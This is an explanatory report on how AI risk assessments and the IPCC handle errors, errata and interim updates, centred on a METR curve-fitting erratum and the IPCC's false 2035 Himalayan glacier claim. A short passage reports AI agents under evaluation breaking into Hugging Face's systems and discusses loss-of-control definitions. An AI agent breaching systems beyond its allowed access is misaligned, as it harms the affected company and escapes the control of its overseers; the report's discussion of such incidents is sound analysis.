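# Correcting errors in AI risk assessments: errata, interim updates and public response

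## What AI risk assessments are and the ways they can be wrong

An AI risk assessment gathers evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause, for use by governments, companies and the public. Like any long technical document, it will contain mistakes, and its publishers must decide whether to correct each one, how soon, and in what form and words. These decisions are harder in AI than in fields that change more slowly, because a true statement about AI systems can go out of date within weeks, and outsiders then can't easily tell it from one that was false from the start.

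### Who writes the assessments

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK government's notice on the report, an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) synthesise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Over 100 experts guided their work, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

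The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its 40 members must give the General Assembly an annual report, may add thematic briefs whenever they see a need, and have no power to regulate. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Assessment bodies are groups like this one that review existing evidence and report on it to governments or the public.

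Independent evaluators produce much of the evidence that assessment bodies review. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can carry out on their own. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also report on their own models, usually releasing each one with a system card that describes its safety tests and risk findings. Some also publish risk reports, in which they use such findings to argue how much danger their models pose.

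The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded by two UN agencies in 1988, has been doing comparable work for much longer. Volunteer scientists from around the world review the published literature on climate change for it, without doing new research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. A full round of reports takes roughly five to seven years. The IPCC once published a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and afterwards it wrote a procedure for handling errors.

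### Five ways of being wrong

An error of fact is a statement that was wrong on the information available when its authors wrote it. METR made one in its best-known measurement. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gets the number by fitting a curve to each model's passes and failures:

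$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the 50% time horizon, and *β* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the *h* and *β* that made the observed results most likely, but its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with *β* squared, which made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass nearly all the shorter tasks, and a flatter curve can fit those results only by crossing 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the error inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

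Nobody needed new evidence to see that this was a mistake. The remedy for such a mistake is an erratum, a published notice that corrects an error in a document already issued. METR published its erratum on 3 March 2026 as one line in the changelog, the dated list of changes on its results page.

By then, the Safety Report had already relied on METR's work from before the fix. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in it that the best systems reached 50% success only on software tasks of "just over two hours", and 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures are probably a case of upstream error, an error in a source that an assessment cites and then repeats. The error may be very small, since the models were already some months old and the penalty distorted older models less. An upstream error has to be corrected at the source and then by an erratum in each document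 that copied it, which depends on somebody noticing the first correction. Fault is also awkward to assign. The IPCC's test is whether the authors could have avoided the error with the information they had. METR could have, but Bengio and colleagues would have had to rerun METR's analysis, which is public but which few people citing a number would think to check.

An assessment can draw too strong a conclusion even when every number in it is right. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at just under 12 hours. When METR left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because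 only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that different conventions for timing the humans could shift the results by more than a quarter.

Critics had pointed out weaknesses in METR's task set earlier. Frontier models' progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours on METR's scale, and *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in that range, far too few to support the conclusions people were drawing about national races and research priorities. *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, raised the concern that models had seen the answers in training. Of 35 task families its author could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR's own test mostly resolves this second concern, because removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons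 by only 5% to 10%, although Opus 4.6 was a big exception.

An assessment that reported "12 hours" without the interval would contain no false number for an erratum to replace. Competent reviewers can also disagree about how much can be concluded from 14 tasks, and the IPCC bars using its error procedure for new interpretations of old evidence. If assessors misjudge the weight of the evidence, the fitting remedy is a new assessment, in which authors and reviewers go through all the evidence again.

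The Safety Report's two-hour figure was out of date by the end of the month it was published, which was a larger problem than METR's penalty term. The report covered evidence published before December 2025, and the figure was a fair account of that evidence. But METR added Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February 2026, and even after the March correction that model's horizon was about five times as long. Results on hacking tests have changed as quickly. In April 2026 a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run.

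A finding overtaken by new evidence calls for an interim update, a short report issued between full reports to cover that evidence. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the speed of the field as their reason for publishing the first of their interim updates, which they call Key Updates. The UN panel's thematic briefs can serve the same purpose.

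A body issues an erratum when a sentence was wrong on the day it was published, and an update when the sentence was right at that date but readers should no longer rely on it. Presenting a real mistake as an update hides it, while issuing errata whenever the world changes makes the body look careless about statements that were correct when published. The two-hour sentence arguably needs both, because an erratum alone would change the figure by at most a fifth and leave readers with a number five times too small.

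It isn't always clear whether events have made a finding out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the first brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February finding looks out of date under this looser definition, but it may still hold under the original one because people did halt the incident.

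Risk assessments can also contain forecasts that turn out wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's guess that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. The author decided this was too low when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours so early. If the forecaster reasoned sensibly from what was known, there is no error for an erratum to correct. The forecast should instead be scored by comparing the stated probability with what happened and publishing the result.

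The Brier score, the usual method for scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked whether six years of AI progress might soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, gave it 8%. If it happens, the experts score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and about 0.006. One result proves little about either group, because a track record takes many forecasts. Forecasts can also be scored only if the measure they rely on still works when the date arrives. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of that 15-to-40-hour range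 is above this limit.

### Three decisions after a reported error

When someone reports a mistake, the assessment body has to decide whether the text is actually wrong. This requires people who know the subject and a rule for distinguishing errors from disagreements and from new developments. How to correct the text is a separate, editorial decision. The body can replace the sentence and log the change, attach a note, or withdraw the passage. It can also make a silent edit, changing the document without notice, but then people who have already quoted the old version won't know it changed.

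The remaining decision is what to say in public, and when. A body can make this decision before the other two, because it can issue a holding statement, a notice that it is examining a possible error, before it knows whether there is one. The response time therefore runs from the first credible report of an error to the body's public acknowledgement of it, not to the corrected text.

The IPCC and METR both separate these decisions. Under the IPCC's fact sheet on alleged errors, one group of officials decides whether to act, errata go on the website afterwards, and a public explanation is optional. METR corrected its numbers on 3 March 2026 with a single line, and on 20 March published a long post on the cause, the size of the effect and other modelling choices that might matter as much. A body that treats all three as one decision will say nothing until it has settled the slowest of them.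 But a body that speaks before it has checked may apologise for a sentence that was correct.

### Overstating and understating a risk

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says more bluntly that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. An error in an assessment pushes its readers towards acting too early or waiting too long.

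If an assessment overstates a risk, money and rules go to a hazard that is smaller than claimed, and rules are hard to repeal. People who already distrusted the body that published it also gain a real error to cite against it. If an assessment understates a risk, a ministry or a company leaves out a safeguard it would otherwise have built, and the harm may occur before the correction, which can't undo it. Understatements are probably also harder to catch, because an inflated claim annoys people who have a reason to check it, while a reassuring one may go unchallenged until something goes wrong. Exaggeration is still not safe, because a body that exaggerates habitually will have trouble getting people to listen to an important warning.

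A single error can overstate some capabilities and understate others. METR's penalty term overstated the length of task that the strongest models could finish half the time (their 50% horizon). It also lowered the 80% horizons of models generally, understating what they could do fairly reliably, which is closer to what an official worried about real-world use would want to know. Because it shortened weak models' 50% horizons and lengthened those of strong ones, it made progress between them look somewhat faster than it was.

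Evidence on how best to handle such errors comes from several kinds of sources, which differ in what they can prove. The IPCC's glacier claim is a single well-documented case, so it shows how one response played out but not how a different one would have gone. Written procedures describe what an organization has promised to do, which it may not follow through on. The corrections that AI evaluators and developers have published since 2025 show what they do in practice, but only for errors that somebody found and admitted. Researchers who track a wrong figure after its correction can measure whether the people who used it learned of the correction. Surveys show what people think of experts who admit mistakes, and experiments can isolate the effect of the admission itself, though often with an invented case and readers who have nothing at stake. There is more argument than data on how soon to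 speak publicly about an error, and argument can clarify the trade-off but can't measure it.

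## How the IPCC handled its false claim about Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report came out in 2007 in several volumes, each by a separate group of scientists. Working Group II wrote the 938-page volume on how climate change affects people and nature, which appeared in April. Its chapter on Asia included half a page on Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC (2007) wrote there that the chance of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. It added that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

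The two sentences can't both be true, since glaciers that have disappeared don't cover 100,000 square kilometres. The starting area was also about 15 times too large, because Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres. The date was far outside what glaciologists thought possible. Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times faster between 1999 and 2035 than they had between 1960 and 1999. The claim was an error of fact, because discovering these problems took no new research. Working Group I had documented glacier melt around the world in its own volume that year.

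### Where the date came from

Working Group II cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article about an unpublished study by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. According to Cogley and colleagues, the study gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance. Hasnain had mentioned 2035 in an interview, and only for the central and eastern Himalaya. Oneindia's *Pachauri calls Indian govt. report on melting Himalayan glaciers as "voodoo science"* (2010) reports that Hasnain later called the remark "speculative" and blamed the IPCC for using it.

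The sentence about shrinking area has a different origin. Cogley and colleagues matched it to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC's sentence wrongly gives the year as 2035 and applies the figures to the Himalaya alone.

Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2010), think the IPCC's authors never saw Kotlyakov's paper and copied from a source they didn't cite. In April 1999 the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* had printed both sentences in nearly the same words, with 2350 already changed to 2035. It also printed a table of retreating glaciers almost identical to the IPCC's. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but both tables give the rate as about 135 metres a year instead of 23, the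 result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. WWF's table has the right number. The shared error is good evidence that the IPCC's text came from the magazine, because two sets of authors are unlikely to have made it independently. Banerjee and Collins also suggest that somebody added the WWF citation late, after a reviewer complained about the lack of references, but they call this part speculation.

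The 2035 date was partly an error in the IPCC's source, because WWF did print it. But the 500,000 figure does not appear in WWF's report, and anyone who checked the citation would have seen that. The IPCC's rules allowed authors to use reports that had not been peer-reviewed, provided they checked the quality of each one.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Experts and governments reviewed the chapter in two rounds before publication, and the IPCC later put their comments and the authors' replies online. In the first round nobody pointed out the errors. One reviewer asked the authors to remove the glacier table but gave no reason, and the authors dismissed the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment".

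The second round of review brought 16 comments on the glacier section, 12 from experts and four from governments. Yale Climate Connections compared the replies with the published text and found that the authors said they had made revisions in response to eight comments, but had changed nothing in five of those cases. The reviewer David Saltz noticed that the text predicted the glaciers would vanish but also that 100,000 square kilometres of them would remain. The authors replied that they had missed this, but did not correct it. Another reviewer pointed out that a table containing only Himalayan glaciers couldn't show that they were melting faster than glaciers elsewhere. The authors replied "Revised the section", but the text stayed the same. When the Japanese government questioned how probable the melting was, the authors added "likely" to the second sentence and left "very high" in the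 first.

Chris Field, the Stanford professor who took over Working Group II in 2008, later said that none of the experts had noticed how poorly supported the numbers were. This is partly fair. In the comments that Banerjee and Collins describe, reviewers questioned the logic, the probability and the references, but none said outright that 2035 was impossible. Still, following up almost any of these comments would have exposed the problem. The authors had to answer every comment, and they did, but evidently nobody checked the answers against the final draft.

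Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck and a lead author for Working Group I, says he did raise the date itself. He told Hood (2010), in *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*, that he had notified colleagues of the mistake in late 2006. Kaser said the number was "as wrong as can be wrong" and would take at least 12 degrees Celsius of warming. He said other glaciologists had missed it because they were all focused on the Working Group I volume. But Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, denied ever receiving a warning. Lal is quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) as saying that Kaser had contacted neither him nor any of the chapter's other authors. The two accounts can't both be complete, and the main evidence for an early warning is Kaser's own account.

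### The public dispute

For over two years after publication, the date drew little public criticism. In July 2009, *India Attacks Western Climate Alarmism* (Lamont, Chaffin and Harvey, 2009) reported that India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, rejected predictions that the glaciers might disappear within 40 years. By its account, he objected to Western alarm in general and did not single out the IPCC's date.

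On 9 November 2009 the minister released a government discussion paper by the retired geologist Vijay Kumar Raina, who argued that the glaciers' retreat was not unusual. Rajendra Pachauri, the chair of the IPCC, responded the same day. He told Randeep Ramesh (2009), in *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report*, that the paper was "unsubstantiated research" and the minister's position "an extremely arrogant statement", and that such claims were reminiscent of "climate change deniers and school boy science". The phrase most often associated with Pachauri, "voodoo science", appeared in *New Scientist*'s coverage the following January. He later apologised for it, according to the Deccan Herald.

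Pachauri had some reason to be sceptical. Nobody had peer-reviewed Raina's paper, and the minister was using it to deny that conclusive evidence linked global warming to the glaciers' retreat. Cogley and colleagues, who had no interest in defending the 2035 date, also faulted the paper for suggesting that the glaciers were responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. So a correct objection to the IPCC's date came with bad arguments, from a politician with a position to defend. But Pachauri rejected the paper for its lack of peer review while defending a claim that had not been peer-reviewed either. *Climate chief was told of false glacier claims before Copenhagen* (2010) reports that he told a reporter from *The Times* in January that "we never looked at this 2035 number".

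On 13 November the journal *Science* published an article by the Indian journalist Pallava Bagla about glaciologists who doubted the IPCC's claim. Around the same time, a discussion of Raina's paper among a group of scientists led Cogley, a geographer at Trent University in Canada, to look up the IPCC's sources. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) reports that he found both the *New Scientist* article and the paper with the date of 2350. Cogley credited the Texas state climatologist, John Nielsen-Gammon, with telling him about the errors. On 5 December the BBC published a second article by Bagla, headlined "Himalayan glaciers melting deadline 'a mistake'", which considered whether somebody had mistyped the year.

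The IPCC did not respond publicly to either article. Bagla says he asked Pachauri in November about the date. Pachauri said he learned of the problem only in January and might have missed an email, because his office handled much of his correspondence. Both accounts reflect badly on the IPCC, because either its chair knew of the problem and did nothing, or nobody told him that articles in *Science* and on the BBC's website had questioned one of the panel's claims.

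The IPCC could respond faster when it recognised a problem. In November hackers had released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, an affair the press called "Climategate". On 4 December, the day before the BBC article, Physics Today's *Climate data allegations to be investigated* (2009) reported that Pachauri had promised to look into the allegations in detail and then take a position. He issued no similar holding statement about the glaciers for another six weeks.

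In early January, Lal was still defending the chapter. He told *New Scientist* that he "outright rejected" the idea that the IPCC was wrong, and said any error was Hasnain's. The *Sunday Times* covered the story on 17 January, and the next day Pachauri told AFP that the IPCC would take a position "in the next two or three days". On 19 January he told Bloomberg, "We're not changing anything till we make an assessment", according to CounterVortex's *UN climate panel admits error; glaciers keep melting*. The IPCC published its statement on 20 January, within the time Pachauri had given. *Science* put the letter by Cogley and colleagues online the same day and printed it on 29 January.

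### How long the response took

The response time depends almost entirely on the event that starts the clock.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the statement of 20 January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaser's warning to colleagues (disputed) | Late 2006 | A little over three years |
| Publication of the volume | April 2007 | About two years and nine months |
| Indian minister rejects glacier predictions | 24 July 2009 (press report) | 180 days |
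| Indian government releases Raina's paper | 9 November 2009 | 72 days |
| Bagla's article in *Science* | 13 November 2009 | 68 days |
| Bagla's article for the BBC | 5 December 2009 | 46 days |
| Pachauri learns of the error, by his own account | About 12 January 2010 | About 8 days |
| *Sunday Times* article | 17 January 2010 | 3 days |

Counting Pachauri's email of 18 January as the first acknowledgement would take two days off each of these figures.

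If Kaser did send his warning, the IPCC took two years and nine months to respond, counting from April 2007, because it couldn't publicly acknowledge an error in the report before publishing it. His warning would have been highly credible, since he was a lead author who specialises in glaciers. If it never arrived, the best starting points are Bagla's two articles. The response came 68 days after the one in *Science*, which reported expert doubts about the claim, and 46 days after the one for the BBC, which suggested a specific mistake that anyone could check. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010, also put the delay at more than a month, according to Skeptical Science's *Himalayan glaciers*.

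Pachauri's own figure of about eight days is the only one that looks quick, but it measures only how fast the IPCC acted once its chair was paying attention. The organisation did reasonably well from then on. Most of the delay came earlier, when the people who knew about the error had no reliable way to get anyone at the IPCC to examine it.

### What the statement said

The statement of 20 January runs to four paragraphs and doesn't mention an error until halfway through. It lists the offices of the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs of the working groups, but names no individuals. It opens with a long quotation about how shrinking glaciers will reduce water supplies, taken from the Synthesis Report, which combines the main findings of all the volumes. The officers call this conclusion "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science".

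The IPCC (2010) then explains that a paragraph in the Working Group II volume "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers are retreating and when they will disappear. The officers say the IPCC's standards of evidence were not properly applied in drafting the paragraph. They regret "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures in this instance" and reaffirm their commitment to those procedures.

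The year 2035 does not appear in the statement. Readers have to find the paragraph from a footnote, which gives its section number and adds that part of it also appears in the volume's Technical Summary. The officers also do not say that the claim is false. A poorly substantiated estimate can still be right, whereas Cogley and colleagues wrote in *Science* that the claim "conflicts with knowledge of glacier-climate relationships and is wrong". The officers express regret about the procedure, but not about any effect on people who may have relied on the date, and they do not promise to correct the chapter.

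The statement also gives no correct date, which was reasonable because there wasn't one. Many news reports treated 2350 as the true figure. The Associated Press, in *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010), wrote that 2035 was hundreds of years earlier than the data indicated and that somebody had apparently transposed the digits. But Kotlyakov's 2350 referred to an 80% loss of glacier area worldwide, not to the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, so replacing 2035 with it would have introduced another unsupported date. Field confirmed that *New Scientist* was a source for the chapter but did not confirm that the 2350 paper was.

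The officers could still have quoted the sentence, said that no published research supported it, and explained that Himalayan glaciers were shrinking at about the same rate as glaciers elsewhere. The letter in *Science* shows that this information was available to them. In their defence, they had only a few days to agree on wording, and they may have wanted to admit only what they had confirmed, which was that the claim came from a weak source that had not been checked. That would justify a cautious first notice, but the IPCC did not follow it with a fuller one that gave the date and said it was wrong.

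In the short run, the IPCC's vague wording hid little because journalists supplied the missing details. Raloff's *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* quoted most of the false sentence, including the date, and reported that the panel had acknowledged a mistake. *MIT Technology Review* noted that the statement did not quote the error and got Field to confirm which claim it was about. The magazine also published a correction, because one of its own features had repeated the 2035 date. But the IPCC had left the explanation to other people, and some of them got it wrong, as with the date of 2350.

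Pachauri was more direct at a press conference on 23 January, where he called the forecast "a regrettable error", according to *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (Nair, 2010). But he also suggested that it had done some good by raising awareness of the threat to the glaciers. In a *Guardian* interview of 2 February, republished by Common Dreams (2010), he declined to apologise personally, saying that he could not be responsible for "every word in a 3,000 page report" and that an apology would be "populist". He also admitted that the mistake had "cost us dear" and that the IPCC had been weak at responding to criticism. Within about a month, the IPCC's leaders had defended the claim, expressed regret for the procedure behind it, called it an error and refused to apologise for it.

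### Correcting the chapter

The statement did not change the report. In February 2010 Banerjee and Collins found that readers could still download the glacier section with no sign of the error.

The deletion appears in the version of the IPCC's *Errata* (2012) for the volume dated 11 December 2012, though the IPCC may have listed it earlier. In this version and in the IPCC's *Errata* (2013), the panel replaces the passage with "Many Himalayan glaciers are retreating". It also removes the repeated claim from the Technical Summary, corrects the arithmetic in the table, and drops a reference to Hasnain's work. The correction is sound and rightly gives no new date, but it is hard to use. The entry lists lines 32 to 43 in the second column of page 493 for deletion without mentioning 2035 or giving a reason, so readers need the printed page to find out what the IPCC withdrew.

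The archived web version of the section still contains the whole paragraph with the false forecast, including the date. The only warning is a bracketed link above it that reads "Errata." Yet the IPCC corrected a more minor error, the wrong retreat rate, directly in the table below.

The IPCC was more direct in its next report, in 2014. Bagla's *Scientific American* article, *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*, quotes a passage that calls the 2035 claim an "erroneous" assessment. Bagla regarded this as the first real admission, about four years after the statement, because the IPCC had until then expressed only regret.

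### The Netherlands error

In early February 2010, Dutch media reported another mistake in the same volume. The chapter on Europe stated that 55% of the Netherlands was below sea level. The true share was 26%. The 55% figure also included the 29% of the country that was above sea level but could flood from rivers.

DutchNews' *Anger over second climate panel error* (2010) reported that the environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, told parliament she would not accept any more mistakes. The figures came from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL). An agency spokesman told *Volkskrant* that the IPCC had added the two percentages together, implying that the error was the IPCC's.

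PBL's *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report*, however, states that the agency had supplied the text containing the mistake. It gives the page number, the wrong sentence and the corrected sentence, with a breakdown of the 55%. It also says that the error does not affect the conclusion that the country is vulnerable to flooding. In a BBC report that July, reposted by Climate Change Psychology (2010), the agency said that the error "was not the fault of the IPCC" and that a PBL employee had made it as a contributing author.

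Readers can learn from this correction alone what was wrong and what is right, which they could not do with the glacier statement. But further down the same page, the agency says 59% of the land is susceptible to flooding (55% inside the rings of dykes and 4% outside them), which differs from the total in the correction, although the two seem to measure the same thing.

The IPCC also did better this time. The Dutch government said on 5 February that it was asking the panel for an explanation, according to *Netherlands adds to UN climate report controversy* (2010). By 13 February, eight days later, the IPCC had issued a background note that identified the wrong figure and explained its source, according to ENN's *New error in UN Climate report*. The panel pointed out that others had made the same mistake, including the Dutch transport ministry, which had put the share of the country below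 sea level at about 60%, according to DutchNews' *UN climate panel admits Dutch sea level error* (2010). The corrected sentence in the errata says that about 55% of the country is "at risk of flooding".

This contrast should be interpreted cautiously, because the Dutch error was much easier to handle. The number was right but wrongly described, a single agency held the data, and nobody disputed the correct answer. The IPCC had also just been through a month of bad press about the glaciers, which gave it a strong reason to act quickly.

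### The IPCC's defence

IPCC chair Pachauri argued in *Don't Hound the Climate Scientists* that critics were using one error in a rigorous document of nearly 3,000 pages to obscure the reality of climate change. The IPCC's defenders added that its main conclusions did not depend on the glacier date, which appears in neither the Synthesis Report nor the summary for policymakers. Pachauri told the Business Standard that the IPCC as a rule gives ranges and scenarios and never says that something will happen by a certain date.

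The people who exposed the mistake still largely trusted the IPCC's work. Cogley said he was convinced that the great bulk of it was trustworthy. *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly* (Kargel, 2010) called the paragraph containing the mistake a "comedy of errors" in an otherwise almost entirely accurate document.

The best evidence comes from a review that the Dutch parliament requested on 28 January 2010 because of the reported errors. *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, traced 32 summary conclusions about regional effects of climate change back to the chapters and research behind them. It found no significant errors. One conclusion contained a minor inaccuracy, a range of 75 to 250 million Africans facing water stress that should have been 90 to 220 million, and seven had sources that the reviewers could not fully trace. PBL had a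 stake in the outcome, since it had caused one of the reported errors and its staff had contributed to IPCC reports, but a committee of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work. PBL also ran a public website for a month where experts could report possible errors. It received about 40 submissions, published them all with its replies, and addressed the three relevant ones in the review.

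So the defence holds for the main conclusions, but the claim that there was only one error is wrong. Besides the mistakes about the glaciers and the Netherlands, the reviewers found a third significant one in the regional chapters. The IPCC had predicted that the productivity of anchovy fisheries off West Africa would fall by 50 to 60%, but the research it cited had projected that extreme wind and turbulence would fall by that much. The reviewers did not have time to check every statement, so there may have been others. Some defenders also made errors. *Skeptical Science* says that the 2035 claim was not in the Technical Summary, but according to the IPCC's footnote, it was.

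Counting pages is also a poor measure of how much an error matters. Most of the 3,000 pages had few readers, while newspapers around the world repeated the 2035 date. Cogley and colleagues note that Pachauri had recently repeated it himself. Hundreds of millions of people live downstream of these glaciers. For anyone planning their water supply, a date 25 years away would have been among the most important statements in the report.

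More importantly, the defence addresses how much the error mattered, but much of the criticism was about how the IPCC had responded to it. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post by climate scientists sympathetic to the panel, argued that organisations should be judged by how they deal with errors, since all of them make some. The IPCC's main conclusions were sound, so it could have admitted the error and withdrawn the date completely without weakening anything else it had said.

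### What a single case can show

The glacier case is unusually good evidence about how a false statement gets into an assessment and stays there. The reviewers' comments, the authors' replies, the statement and the errata are all public, so anyone can compare what people knew with what they did. Readers can see that authors marked comments as dealt with when they weren't, without having to know what would have happened otherwise.

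The case is much weaker evidence about how much harm the slow response did. The story broke about two months after the release of hacked emails that critics had used to accuse climate scientists of manipulating data, and the Copenhagen climate summit had ended in disappointment in December. The climate scientist Mike Hulme argued at the time that these two events had allowed critics to attack the IPCC openly, and that the glacier error took on "considerable symbolic significance" as a result. In a quieter year, the same error and statement might have attracted little attention. Any loss of trust in early 2010 could have come from the emails, the summit, the error itself, the delay or Pachauri's remarks, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

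It is also unclear whether speaking sooner would have helped. If the IPCC had issued a holding statement on 6 December, the day after the BBC article, opponents of an agreement would have had a fresh admission of doubt to quote during the Copenhagen summit, which opened on 7 December. The IPCC avoided that by waiting, but in January *The Times* asked Pachauri whether he had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment at the summit, an idea he called "ridiculous". A notice in December would have ruled out that question, though the negotiations might have gone worse.

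## The errata procedure the IPCC adopted afterwards

In March 2010, two months after the glacier statement, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC worked. The council, which the world's national science academies had set up, appointed twelve experts led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. More than 400 people gave them written or spoken evidence.

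### What the InterAcademy Council found

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that many people who answered the reviewers' questionnaire thought communication was a major weakness of the IPCC. They complained mainly about slow and inadequate responses to errors, and about leaders who seemed to be promoting particular policies. The reviewers gave the glacier statement as an example, criticising it for coming late and not admitting an error.

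The IPCC's leaders gave the reviewers two explanations. The top communications job had been vacant at the time, and relations had broken down between the Secretariat, the IPCC's small permanent office in Geneva, and the disbanded teams behind the 2007 report. Any assessment body that relies on volunteers is likely to have the second problem, because authors return to their own work once a report is out and nobody is assigned to answer for it.

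The reviewers also blamed the IPCC's structure. The Panel, made up of the member governments, made all major decisions at annual sessions. Senior officials met monthly in between, but they lacked authority, and others sometimes ignored or overturned their decisions. The reviewers recommended an Executive Committee of no more than 12 people that could approve minor corrections and respond to errors between sessions. Three members would be independent, including some from outside climate science. The reviewers also wanted a communications strategy, with a plan for answering criticism quickly and rules on who could speak for the organisation.

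To catch more errors before publication, the InterAcademy Council proposed changes to the review of drafts. Reviewers had sent in 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 report, which made it hard for the authors to consider each one. The council wanted each chapter's review editors, who oversee the handling of comments, to pick out the most important ones for a detailed reply. This might have drawn attention to the doubts about the glacier section. But the editors would also have had to compare the replies with the final draft to catch authors who said they had revised the text when they hadn't.

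The council concluded that poor communication had contributed to a decline in public trust in climate science. It cited polls from the United States and Britain, but those polls can't separate the effect of the IPCC's response from that of the hacked emails.

The IPCC adopted much of this advice. It set up an Executive Committee at its May 2011 session in Abu Dhabi, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011). But the minutes of a January 2013 meeting (IPCC, 2013) list eleven members, all of them the IPCC's own elected officers. The IPCC also adopted a communications strategy in June 2012, which seems to have helped. In the same minutes, officials were pleased with how fast they had answered a challenge to a draft of the next report. They attributed the speed partly to having to consult only one working group instead of the whole communications team.

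The council's advice on published errors mostly covered who should decide and who should speak, and did not explain how to establish whether a sentence was wrong. The IPCC's Bureau, the group of elected scientists who oversee its assessments, had begun discussing that question in May 2010, before the review was finished. The new co-chairs of Working Group II, whose volume contained the glacier claim, then drafted a procedure, which the IPCC (2010) considered that October. The Panel adopted a longer version in May 2011 and changed its deadlines in October 2013.

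### Reporting an error

Anyone can report a suspected error by email. On its *Error Protocol* page, the IPCC asks for the sender's name, telephone number, organisation and country, along with the chapter, page and line. The Secretariat enters the claim in an internal tracking system, acknowledges it, and forwards it to the current co-chairs of the relevant working group. Anyone else at the IPCC who receives a claim must pass it to the Secretariat.

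A single address for reporting errors deals with one of the failures of 2009 by making it obvious where to write. Cogley, the geographer who traced the 2035 date, told Reuters that he had posted his finding on a website for glaciologists and that it hadn't occurred to him and his colleagues to "tip off the top brass" of the IPCC. IOL's *We got it wrong admit climate scientists* (2011) also quotes him as saying that no procedure for fixing errors existed at the time. The address doesn't help if critics publish their doubts elsewhere and nobody at the IPCC forwards them, since the protocol does not require officials to monitor the press.

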